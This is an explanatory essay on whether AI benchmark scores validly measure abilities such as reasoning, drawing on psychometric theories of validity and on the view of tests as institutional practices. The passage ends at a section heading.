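# Validity of AI capability benchmarks: tests as cognitive measurements and as institutional practices

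## What is an AI benchmark, and what does validity mean?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, researchers and governments use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks test language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each question or task is called an item. Some benchmarks contain short exam-style questions, while others contain programming jobs or long tasks that a system has to carry out with tools. People often report the results as abilities, saying, for example, that one model is better at mathematics than another or reasons better than last year's version.

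Benchmarks are fairly cheap to run and easy to repeat, which probably explains much of their popularity. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that can help organisations short of time, expertise or money, but adds that they cannot meet every purpose of an evaluation. Calling a benchmark an instrument assumes that its score depends on an ability such as reasoning, as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. Psychologists and educational testers have had to ask whether the same assumption holds for their own tests, and Shepard (2016), an education researcher, counts a century of disagreement over the answer. Their field, psychometrics, has at least produced a vocabulary for discussing the problem.

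### From one item to a published score

An invented benchmark item could read: "Which number is larger, 2.11 or 2.9? Reply with the number only." The benchmark's answer key lists 2.9 as correct. The item is based on an error that Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) mentions as typical of AI's odd lapses.

A program sends the item to the model, usually inside a template that adds instructions and perhaps a few solved examples. This program and its settings are called the harness. The settings determine, for example, whether the model may use a calculator and how long its answer may be. The model replies, "The larger number is 2.9." A lenient grading rule compares the last number in the reply with the key and awards 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A strict rule compares the whole reply with the key and awards 0, because the key contains only a number. Neither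 rule works for open-ended items, since the same idea can be worded in many ways, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade the replies. This is convenient but a little circular, because the grader is the same kind of system as the one being tested.

The harness repeats these steps for every item. If the model gets a grade of 1 on 180 of 200 items and 0 on the rest, its average grade is 0.9, and the developer prints "90%" in a table next to the figures for rival models. The table doesn't show which 20 items the model failed, or whether the grading rule was the lenient or the strict one.

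NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations from an international network of measurement bodies, expressly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that even if evaluators follow good practice at every step, somebody can still draw an unsupported conclusion from the results.

### What 90% might mean

At least three different claims can stand behind the figure:

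- The system scored 90% on these items.
- It would score about 90% on similar items.
- It has mathematical ability.

The claim about these 200 items is close to a plain record of the results. Apart from grading mistakes, the main uncertainty is that a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a second run might yield 178 or 183 correct answers. More runs reduce this uncertainty.

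Anyone who says that the system would score about 90% on similar items is treating the 200 as a sample from a larger stock of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a statistical guide in February 2026, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the larger stock "generalized accuracy". When grades of 0 and 1 average 0.9, their standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the standard error of the average is 0.3/√200, or about 0.021. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from roughly 86% to 94%. Rerunning the same 200 items can narrow the interval only up to a point, because much of the uncertainty comes from which questions were included. A rival model that scores 87% might therefore be clearly behind on these 200 items while the data give no good reason to expect it to be behind on 200 new ones. NIST, which used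 data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, notes that such pairs can occur.

The interval also depends on the items being something like a random draw, but benchmark developers rarely draw at random from anything; they write or collect questions that seem suitable to them. It is also hard to judge which questions are "similar". On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, NIST found only a weak relation between the question writers' difficulty labels and the items' difficulty for the models. The labels may be poor, as NIST allows. But if different things are hard for people and for models, two items that look alike to their author may not be alike for a model, and it becomes unclear which stock of questions the 90% refers to.

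A claim that a system has mathematical ability is different, because testing it on more items of the same sort would not settle the claim. A system with that ability should also do well on tasks unlike the benchmark, such as noticing that a problem has no solution or finding the gap in somebody else's proof. A system could score 90% on the items, and on thousands more like them, using a method that fails when the format changes. The article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of AI that can solve a complex differential equation yet might insist that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. Angelina Wang, an information scientist at Cornell, says there that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well "but not underlying traits and capabilities". Her statement is expert opinion and the decimal example is an anecdote, so neither shows how often the inference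 from score to ability fails, but both are reasons not to take it for granted.

### Reliability, and a scale that is always wrong

Psychometricians call mathematical ability a construct, meaning an attribute that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Their main rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The *Validity* chapter of the 2014 edition gives mathematics achievement, depression and self-esteem as examples of constructs. According to the chapter, testers should begin by describing what the construct includes and how it differs from related constructs. Even this first step is difficult for AI. Stanford HAI describes a workshop at which researchers responded to deliberately provocative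 statements about AI. They had almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" in an AI system, or on whether such a property exists.

Reliability is how far scores would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), a chapter in a US report on high-stakes school testing, describes the usual ways to estimate it. Testers can give the same test twice, give two parallel versions of it, or check whether people perform consistently across items that target the same skill. When judges grade essays, testers also compare the scores that different judges give.

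A benchmark average can hide how consistently models answer individual questions, so two equal averages can come with quite different chances of success on the next attempt at a given question. NIST compared two groups of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one with word problems about small tables of data and one that asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models averaged roughly 83% on both. Their results on any single question were more consistent for the table problems than for the logic problems, but their success also varied more from one table problem to another.

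A test can be highly reliable and still give wrong scores. If a bathroom scale adds 3 kg to every reading, a man who weighs 70 kg can step on it ten times and get 73 kg every time. The scale is reliable because its readings agree, but they are wrong, and weighing him again on the same scale will not reveal the error.

But if he only wants to know whether he has lost weight since January, or whether he is heavier than his brother, the scale works well, because both readings contain the same 3 kg error and it cancels out when he compares them. Whether the scale is valid therefore depends on what he means to conclude from the reading. A scale that showed 66, 75 and 71 in quick succession would be a poor guide to any of these conclusions, which is why testers treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

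### Construct validity and its two main threats

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is meant to measure. A scale can be checked against a better scale, but nobody has a trusted second instrument for a language model's mathematical ability. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and theories of validity differ over what it must establish. They agree much more about two common problems, which are that a test may miss part of the construct or may also measure something else.

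Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A reading test with too narrow a range of passages has this defect. So does a mathematics benchmark in which every item has a single number as its answer, a format that is attractive because a program can grade it easily. This benchmark leaves out proof, which is a large part of mathematics. Two models could both score 90% on it even if only one can write a sound proof. The scores may be accurate, but they measure something narrower than "mathematical ability".

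Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. The Standards chapter gives the example of a mathematics test that requires so much reading that pupils still learning English lose marks. The best-known case among benchmarks is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. If the item about 2.11 and 2.9 has circulated on the web with its answer, a model may produce "2.9" because that answer followed the question in its training text, without comparing the decimals. The National Research Council describes the classroom counterpart, in which pupils who practise on the actual test items can score higher without improving at the skill. Contamination is also worse than the scale's constant 3 kg error, because it raises the scores of only those models whose training data contained the items, and so can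 distort the ranking as well as the individual scores. One remedy is to keep the items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a NIST programme that evaluates models on test data they cannot have been exposed to in advance.

Any of these defects matters only if it affects the conclusion someone wants to draw from the test. The Standards chapter acknowledges that nearly all tests omit something that some users want and include something that others would leave out.

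### From several validities to one

Testers used to speak of several validities and match them to kinds of test. Content validity meant that the items covered the subject properly, and it suited school examinations. Criterion validity meant that scores agreed with some outside measure or predicted it, such as later college grades, and it suited selection tests. Construct validity was mostly for attributes like anxiety, which have neither a syllabus to cover nor one obvious outcome to predict. Relying on one kind of evidence for each kind of test could miss other flaws, since an examination can cover the syllabus perfectly and still reward fast readers. Shepard traces the move away from this scheme to reforms that began in the 1970s and rejected separate types of validity evidence for separate types of test. By 1999 the National Research Council could describe validity as a unified concept,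 and the 2014 Standards treat content and prediction as sources of evidence for one overall judgement. They define validity as how far evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". Bandalos (2018), in the textbook chapter *Validity*, remarks that no definition is accepted by everyone in the debate, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting their members' comments on a revision.

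Under this definition, it is strictly a mistake to call a test valid, because testers validate an interpretation of its scores for a particular use. The Standards chapter gives the example of a mathematics test that a school might use to place pupils in courses, to award a diploma or to inform college admission. Placement assumes that the pupil will benefit from a particular course, the diploma that she has mastered a curriculum, and admission that she will cope with college work. Evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the others. Anyone who proposes an interpretation that the test's developer has not supported must supply the evidence for it. The same must hold for the 90%. A model developer who wants to know whether the new model beats the old one on the same items needs much less from the figure than an engineer who wants to let the model check load calculations for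 a bridge.

A final examination makes pupils think, and their answers depend on what they can do, but it also awards a diploma. If the pass mark is 60, a pupil with 60 points graduates and a pupil with 59 does not, although one point is too little to show a difference in their mathematics. Their results differ because of a rule, set by an authority whose decisions employers and colleges accept. A benchmark may also do two jobs. Its score may be the effect of something in the model that solves problems, and it may also give the model a standing that depends on certain people having chosen the items, fixed the harness and agreed to treat the result as important. Testing can therefore be described as a cognitive mechanism or as an institutional practice, and the two descriptions may be compatible. How much of a model's 90% score comes from an ability, and how much from the rules under which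 people produce, publish and reward such scores?

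## What connects a test score to an ability?

Working out how much of a score is due to an ability, and how much to the rules around the test, requires some idea of what it means for a score to come from an ability. Theorists of testing have given three main accounts of this. Suppose a language model gets 90% on a benchmark of logic puzzles and number sequences, and its developer concludes that it reasons well. The three accounts differ widely on what has to be true for the developer to be right.

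### Meaning from a network

The oldest answer comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Both psychologists sat on an American Psychological Association committee that was working out what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. The difficult cases were constructs such as anxiety. An anxiety test may be as good a guide as the psychiatrist's rating used to check it, because the psychiatrist is also judging from a small sample of behaviour.

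They argue that explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for law). Some laws connect constructs with each other, and others connect constructs with things a researcher can observe, such as sweating palms. The laws may be only statistical tendencies. At least some of them must involve something observable, because otherwise no result could count against the network.

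Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology examination. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) That result is enough for predicting sweaty palms, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which would be surprising for a test of ambition. None of these figures would be convincing alone, but together they match a theory of anxiety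 and fit the ambition explanation badly.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been poorly designed, and the data alone don't show which. If the orthodox theory of paranoia predicts certain answers to an inkblot test and paranoid patients don't give them, either the test or the theory could be at fault.

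Cronbach and Meehl also expect validity to come in degrees, and they show how a researcher might set upper and lower limits on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variance in the scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then perhaps at least 0.60² = 36% does. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. The lower limit is uncertain, because the test and the laboratory task may share something other than creativity.

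### Where reasoning sits among human abilities

The developer's claim requires a network that includes reasoning. Psychologists already have such a network for people, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) works through CHC theory as an example for language models and reports that many psychometricians consider it their best-supported framework.

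CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow skills, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. Reasoning is one of the broad abilities in the middle layer, along with working memory, processing speed, visual processing and long-term retrieval. The top layer is a general factor, usually written *g*. Such a factor is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from scores with a statistical model. People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do better than average on the others, and *g* accounts for much of this shared variation. Psychologists still argue about whether *g* is a real property of people or a convenient summary. The network doesn't depend on the answer, because the only role of *g* in it is to predict that the broad abilities will correlate.

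Freiesleben turns the theory into a procedure for building benchmarks. A researcher writes down the network, then builds a benchmark for each narrow skill. In one item, for example, a model might have to give the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. If two teams independently build sequence benchmarks, scores on the two should agree strongly. The researcher then combines the benchmarks for the narrow skills into a weighted average, calls this the reasoning score, and computes it for every model on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

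Then come the correlations. Reasoning scores should rise and fall with scores for related abilities such as working memory, which would be convergent evidence. They should have little to do with scores for abilities that the theory treats as separate, which would be discriminant evidence, and Freiesleben's example here is emotional intelligence. (This sits a little awkwardly with *g*. If emotional intelligence belongs under the general factor at all, some correlation with reasoning is exactly what one should expect, so the researcher has to place it outside.)

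If the correlations come out as predicted, a follower of Cronbach and Meehl could accept the 90% as evidence that the model reasons well, in this network's sense of reasoning. A high score without the correlations would not be enough. One model's results also cannot refute the network, because a positive correlation allows exceptions. A tall person who weighs very little does not refute the correlation between height and weight. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that a language model can be very strong at reasoning and very weak at working memory, and he treats this as a mismatch between theory and data, but the mismatch would have to appear across many models to count against the theory.

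### Validating an inference

The second main answer starts from the rule that testers validate interpretations and not tests. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", and Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made this the centre of his theory in 1989. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as one overall judgement, much as the 2014 Standards later did, and distinguishes six aspects of it. For a reasoning benchmark they come out roughly like this:

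- Content: the tasks are relevant to reasoning and cover its important parts. A benchmark made up of syllogisms alone would leave out planning.
- Substantive: there is a theory of the steps by which test-takers solve the tasks, and evidence that they really take those steps. With people, researchers can ask for thinking aloud or record eye movements.
- Structural: the scoring fits the structure of the construct. A plain average assumes that excellent syllogisms can make up for hopeless planning.
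- Generalisability: the interpretation holds for other tasks, occasions, settings and groups of test-takers.
- External: the scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts. Convergent and discriminant evidence belongs here, and so does success at the work for which somebody wants to use the model.
- Consequential: any harm that follows from using the scores does not come from a flaw in the test, although theorists dispute whether consequences belong to validity at all.

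Messick lets a researcher who can't get one kind of evidence rely more on the others, if she can defend the omission. This is realistic, but it depends a good deal on her honesty.

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, made the judgement more definite in works published in 2006 and 2013. He argued that anyone who proposes an interpretation or use of scores should write out the inferences that lead from the answers to the conclusion, and then look for the weak ones. Kane's inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision, in that order. An example from a paper he published in 1992 helps to show what each one does. In it, schools use a test to place pupils in either calculus or remedial algebra.

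Scoring turns a pupil's answers into a number, on the assumption that the key is right and that the graders followed it. Generalisation treats that number as an estimate of the pupil's average score over many similar tests. Extrapolation uses that average to predict performance outside the test, in this case how well the pupil will cope with calculus. Decision uses the prediction to place the pupil in one course or the other, on the assumption that the pupil will benefit from that course.

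A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Messick found that Kane, in his 1992 analysis, had not asked whether this was a sensible way to place pupils. A chain of inferences can therefore look complete while depending on an unstated assumption.

If the developer claimed only that the model would solve most similar puzzles, he could stop at generalisation. The claim that it "reasons well" also needs extrapolation, and Kane would want evidence that puzzle scores correlate with success at plans, arguments and proofs. Even that may not be enough, because Kane distinguishes observable attributes, such as success at a kind of puzzle, from theoretical constructs. Freiesleben notes that, by Kane's own account, inferences about constructs typically need to be based on a nomological network. So the inferential account isn't quite sufficient on its own for something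 like reasoning.

### The ability as a cause

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A researcher can largely follow Cronbach and Meehl, or Messick, without saying whether reasoning exists, and Borsboom and his colleagues think this leaves out the central question. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes the argument at greater length. He points out that the Wechsler intelligence test comes in a big, heavy box, which makes it very useful for hitting people on the head, but this usefulness has no bearing on whether it measures intelligence.

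Borsboom objects that correlations have no direction, whereas in measurement the thing measured acts on the instrument. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, because both depend on the discharge and its distance, but measuring the loudness is not measuring the lightning. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The same caution applies within CHC theory. Kyllonen and Christal asked in the title of a 1990 paper whether reasoning ability is little more than working-memory capacity, and on Borsboom's view no correlation between the two, however high, could show that they are the same thing.

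Borsboom thinks that "John's intelligence causes John's score" is either meaningless or false, but that differences in intelligence between people may well cause differences in their scores. Weinberger later objected that a latent variable, if it is a cause at all, must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom addressed this objection in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015). The dispute matters to the developer, who is talking about one model. If only differences can be causes, the developer's claim becomes that this model scores higher than others because it reasons better.

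The ideal evidence for such a claim would be an experiment in which researchers change a model's reasoning, hold everything else fixed, and find that the score changes. That is hard to do for so broad an ability, although research on models' internal workings may help. Borsboom accepts that such experiments are sometimes impossible and that the causal relation may hold anyway. He would also look at correlations, but only as signs of a possible cause, not as what makes the test valid.

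Once the attribute exists, Borsboom's standard is easy to meet. He treats validity as a yes-or-no question and leaves how *well* a test measures to other concepts, such as reliability and bias. In one of his examples, a person judges the genetic quality of seed by the height of the grass that grows from it. The method is valid because differences in the seed produce differences in height, and it stays valid after somebody mows half the lawn, even though height now also depends on the mowing. By the same logic, a benchmark can be valid for both reasoning and contamination if differences in each produce differences in scores. Messick would count the contamination against interpreting the scores as a measure of reasoning. Borsboom would treat it as a separate problem, perhaps a serious one, but a developer could then call the benchmark valid without mentioning the contamination.

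Latent-variable theory expresses the causal idea mathematically. The ability and all test scores are put on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is assumed to equal λ × ability + error, where λ is a fixed number for each test. If λ is 0.8 for a syllogism test and 0.7 for a sequence test, and the errors are unrelated, the two tests correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The ability is their only connection, so the correlation should disappear among language models of equal ability. With enough tests, a researcher can check whether the scores follow this pattern. A good fit would support the causal reading but not prove it, because other arrangements can produce the same correlations.

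Some well-known figures are calculated from their components and don't cause them. Socio-economic status, for instance, is a weighted sum of things like salary, education and neighbourhood. Borsboom calls this indexing, as opposed to measurement, and thinks the choice of components is a matter of convention and usefulness. Freiesleben's reasoning score, a weighted average of results on narrow tasks, looks a lot like an index. Averaging alone doesn't make it one, since nearly every test score is a sum of something. The open question is whether the task scores rise together because of something the better models have, or whether "reasoning" is only the name of the total.

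### The case for starting with the network

Freiesleben argues that the nomological account suits language models best. He says it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave like people who reason, and he favours the nomological account mainly because it lets researchers put off that question. Research on the insides of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then talk of measuring models' abilities at all. Freiesleben finds this too strict, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

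The defender could also fall back on the claim that a model's ability simply is its behaviour. But then there is no causal link, since good answers to one set of puzzles don't cause good answers to another. This leaves only a pattern of correlations, which Freiesleben thinks is much the same as a nomological network.

Freiesleben objects that the inferential account helps people justify an interpretation but gives them little help in working out what the construct is. Researchers who cannot agree on what "reasoning" means in an AI system need that help, and building a network makes them write their answer down. Freiesleben would start with a theory of human cognition such as CHC, though he accepts that it may need changes for language models. Readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, so a technical definition close to that sense is safer.

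In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use nomological networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. He wants researchers to start following that advice. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* instead argues for moving from nomological networks to pragmatic theories, which researchers would judge by what they explain.

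### Does the network pick anything out?

Borsboom's main objection to networks is that they don't settle reference, meaning which thing in the world a word stands for. He imagines a small network in which intelligence is positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour. In his example, an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. The data match the theory, but many other things, perhaps including years of schooling, also fit the description, so the match does not single out intelligence. In the thesis, Borsboom wrote that no theoretical term in psychology can be unambiguously identified in this way. The published paper, as Freiesleben quotes it, has the weaker wording "Few, if any".

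Freiesleben replies, in part, that work on language suggests the relations between terms are often enough to characterise them. This is probably true of words, but it doesn't answer the objection. An account of how people use "reasoning" and "planning" might distinguish the two words perfectly without establishing which property of a model, if any, a benchmark measures. Borsboom's distinction between meaning and reference concerns this gap.

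His better reply is that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to get the same people to take many tests, whereas running a model on one more benchmark is easy. More tests yield more predictions, and fewer rival explanations fit them all.

How much this helps depends on the predictions. Suppose that models differ mainly in how much exam-like text they were trained on. Models trained on more of it might do better at syllogisms, sequences and tests of working memory, which would produce every positive correlation the theory predicts. Adding more benchmarks of the same sort would probably just add more positive correlations. To tell reasoning from exposure, a researcher needs a prediction that differs between the two explanations, for example that a model that reasons well will still score well when the puzzles take a form that never appeared in its training text.

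Cronbach and Meehl's account allows for predictions about interventions. Besides studying correlations, they recommend running experiments that change the conditions of a test and watching how people arrive at their answers. If students often go wrong on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score may partly reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. Freiesleben, by contrast, describes a network as translating the meaning of a capability into statistical constraints on benchmarks, which is narrower than the original idea and more exposed to the objection. A network that also includes predictions about interventions is already close to a causal theory, and Borsboom notes that early readers of the 1955 paper interpreted it in both positivist and realist ways.

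Freiesleben also makes the more modest claim that fitting the network is necessary, because any causal structure would produce systematic correlations. But a valid test may show no correlations if the ability it measures doesn't vary. Borsboom gives the example of rods that all have the same length. A metre stick measures each rod correctly, but there is no correlation to find because the lengths are all the same. Similarly, if the leading models all reason about equally well, their reasoning scores may correlate with very little, and the benchmark could still be a sound measure.

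Researchers may not have to choose between the accounts. Freiesleben mentions a proposal, which he traces to Hood and Kane, that they do different jobs: the network supplies the theory, the inferential account covers practical use, and the causal account adds a causal reading where one is possible. This seems sound as a plan for research. A test with unfamiliar puzzles would check a prediction of the network, support extrapolation and hint at causes, and a researcher could run it without first settling on a definition of validity.

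The definitions still conflict in some cases. If every correlation fits but the attribute does not exist, Borsboom would say that the benchmark measures nothing, while Freiesleben thinks that the fit would partly justify using the human vocabulary. This disagreement should matter to an engineer who expects a model to handle a new kind of problem, because she is relying on whatever produced the old scores to work there too. It might not matter to her if the tasks are very similar to the benchmark. Freiesleben's preference for networks therefore makes most sense as advice about where to start, and he accepts that the account would benefit from inferential ideas once legal and ethical questions about benchmark scores become more pressing.

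Starting there requires people to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl describe two people who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. One means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that persuades one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the other that it doesn't. The same can happen with "reasoning". A developer may mean only solving puzzles, while a critic thinks that a good reasoner also gives up a conclusion when somebody refutes it. They could look at the same score of 90%, agree about every correlation, and still disagree about whether the model reasons well.

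## Is a test a cognitive mechanism, an institutional practice, or both?

Cronbach and Meehl, Messick and Borsboom disagree about validity, but they all ask how a score relates to something about the test-taker. Other researchers start with how people use tests, such as to sort children into schools or decide who may practise medicine. On the mechanism view, a test is an instrument, and an attribute of the test-taker causes the scores. On the practice view, a test is a social activity with rules, and its scores have meaning and force because institutions recognise them. Hardly anyone holds either view in a pure form, but answering "both" leaves open which features of a score each view explains.

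### How an item can work as an instrument

The mechanism view is most convincing for simple tests. *Psychology's atomic bomb* (Borsboom & Wijsen, 2017) uses the example of a memory test in which people repeat series of numbers, such as 8-476-3-26-0 and 8938-47-354-3-356. The second series is longer, but remembering it takes the same process and the same mental resources as remembering the first. If Ann recalls more of these series than Ben, a single difference in memory capacity could plausibly explain her advantage on every item. Each item works like a small experiment. The tester creates a situation in which a person can succeed only by remembering, and then records a success or failure that would have happened even without scoring.

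The Rasch model, a standard model in psychometrics, expresses the same idea as a formula. Each person has a single ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − b. The same θ therefore gives a person's chances on every item. If Ann's ability is 1, her odds on an item of difficulty 0 are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of success. On an item of difficulty 2, her odds are e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, which is a 27% chance.

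The formula is a claim about Ann as well as about the test. A manufacturer can check a bathroom scale with a block of iron, but a memory test does nothing until somebody tries to remember something. The test-taker's behaviour is therefore part of the instrument, and a model of how the test works is also a psychological theory, though often a crude one. The Rasch model assumes that among people of equal ability, success on one item doesn't change the odds on the next. Real people get tired, or notice halfway through that they can remember digits as dates, and then the model fits the test badly because it is wrong about the person. Testers tend to treat such a misfit as a defect, even though it may be the most interesting thing the test has revealed about memory. A language model usually receives each benchmark item in a fresh conversation, so it can't carry a trick from one item to the next,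 but anybody who fits a Rasch model to its answers is still making a claim about how language models behave.

A defender of the mechanism view can also point out that institutions have little power over the process. An examination board can declare that everyone has passed, but this won't make Ben remember more numbers.

Much educational testing does not seem to measure a single cognitive mechanism. PISA, the OECD's international school test, is meant to measure preparedness for life. Borsboom and Wijsen cite a typical item, which asks how many bookshelves a carpenter can make from 4 wooden panels, 12 clips and 14 screws. In the Rasch model, on which PISA has relied, a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 can only mean an ability of 1. So anyone who knew a pupil's exact chance of solving the bookshelf problem would know everything the whole test could show about her preparedness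 for life. Borsboom and Wijsen find this absurd. They think the items draw on many different processes, which people have grouped together because they consider them all relevant to life in modern society. The total score is then a constructed index, and a broad AI benchmark with items from law, chemistry and history may well be one too.

This affects what counts as fair. Measurement invariance means that test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. If all PISA items measure one ability, an item that is harder for pupils in one country than for equally able pupils elsewhere biases the comparison, and testers should drop it. If the total score is an index, the case for dropping the item is much weaker. Borsboom and Wijsen think such items may then be more interesting than the ranking of countries, because a government could use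 them to find out which subjects its pupils are unexpectedly weak in.

### Measurements or contests?

The statistician Paul Holland posed this choice in the title of a 1994 comment, "Measurements or contests?" For example, if one runner beats another by a hundredth of a second in an Olympic final, she has won, even if she would lose to the same rival on six days out of ten. Someone who wanted to measure the two women's speed would ask them to run again. The judges don't, because under the rules this race decides who wins.

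Some test results are both measurements and part of an institutional practice. A doping test measures the concentration of a hormone in a winning runner's blood, and officials use the result to decide whether she keeps her medal. A doctor would only need the result to be accurate, but the runner also wants to know who handled the sample and whether the officials had published the limit before the race.

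In *The Contestant Perspective on Taking Tests*, Dorans (2012) maintains that test-takers can be seen as learners, examinees or contestants, and that psychometricians mostly see them as examinees. When a lot depends on the result, he argues, test-takers are contestants, who want clear rules, acceptable scoring and reliable outcomes. He still sees a role for measurement, and wants empirical evidence for any interpretation of the scores. In *Aligning Fairness Assessment With Ensuring Fair Contests for Motivated Test Takers*, Dorans, Syp and Walker use the contestant's perspective to judge whether a test is fair.

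Contestants also want to be able to object. Dorans and Cook, in *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement*, note that test-takers in the United States eventually gained the right to see their scored exams and question the answer key. A wrong key is also a measurement error, but patients have no similar right to challenge a thermometer reading. On an AI benchmark, the contestants are the developers, because they may gain a great deal from first place and the model has nothing to gain.

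Rules seem to matter more as a contest grows. Thorngate and Carroll (1990), in *Tests versus contests*, argue that when people compete for a limited resource, fair contests eventually become unfair as the number of contestants increases. One possible reason is that ties for the top score become more likely. Suppose candidates compete for a scholarship in an examination marked out of 100. With 20 candidates, there will probably be a clear winner. With 20,000, dozens may get 99, and the committee will need another rule to choose among them, perhaps application date, even though the examination measures each candidate as well as it did before.

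### How a score becomes a pass

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle describes facts that depend on human agreement with the formula "X counts as Y in context C." For example, certain pieces of paper (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C), and nothing about the paper itself makes them money.

A pass mark fits the formula. A total of 60 or more (X) counts as a pass (Y) in this school's final examination (C). The pupil's knowledge may have earned her the 60 points, but the school made 60 a pass. Searle also noticed that such rules can be stacked. A tick beside an answer counts as a point, enough points count as a pass, and enough passes count as a diploma. On a benchmark, a reply that matches the key counts as correct, the share of correct replies counts as the model's score, and the highest score on a recognised leaderboard counts as the state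 of the art.

The school can also make errors here, by failing to follow its own rules. If a clerk adds up 62 points and writes down 57, the school has broken its rule. A pupil who fails with 57 this year would pass next year if the school lowered the pass mark to 55, but nobody would have measured anything wrongly in either year.

Some researchers go further and study how a test changes the people around it. For *Beyond washback effect*, Holm and Kousholt (2019) did long-term fieldwork in five Danish schools that used a national literacy test. They object that most research treats a test as an instrument for measuring pupils, improving teaching or exercising political power, and so overlooks what teachers and pupils do with it. They analysed a lesson that prepared pupils for the test and how teachers judged pupils afterwards. They conclude that the test becomes part of how a school decides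 which pupils have *dygtighed*, a Danish word that can mean skill, aptitude or cleverness. If teachers then give harder books to the pupils who did well, the test helps create the differences that next year's test measures.

Dorn (2014) compares modern testing with the Domesday Book, the survey that William the Conqueror ordered of his new kingdom. In his account, testing has served as a ritual and as a way of controlling social mobility, but today it mostly resembles state-building projects like William's survey. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't count against the mechanism view. William's officials counted real ploughs so that he could tax people, and a test that serves the state can likewise measure something real.

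The best argument for the practice view is that a test can have consequences without measuring anything. Borsboom and Wijsen claim that the psychological test has changed power structures as radically as the atomic bomb did. Unlike a bomb, which works only if the physics is right, a test can decide who gets a job even if it measures nothing, as long as employers rely on it.

Dorans and Cook give the example of the US Army, which tested over 1.7 million men during the First World War. Those who read English well took the Alpha test, while the others took Beta, which used pantomime instructions and incomplete pictures. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham treated scores from the two tests as interchangeable and concluded that Black, Jewish, Mediterranean and "Alpine" people were innately less intelligent than "Nordics". Many people believed him, and in 1924 Congress passed a law that restricted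 immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, saying that the scores might not represent any single thing and depended on knowledge of English.

The scores had authority before anybody had established what they meant, as the practice view would predict. But Brigham withdrew his first conclusion for reasons to do with measurement. Somebody who thinks tests are only a way of exercising power can condemn that conclusion as harmful but has more trouble calling it false. *Philosophy and language testing* identifies this weakness in a similar view of language tests, which makes little use of the idea that words refer to things in the world and does not address what exists.

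### Do consequences belong to validity?

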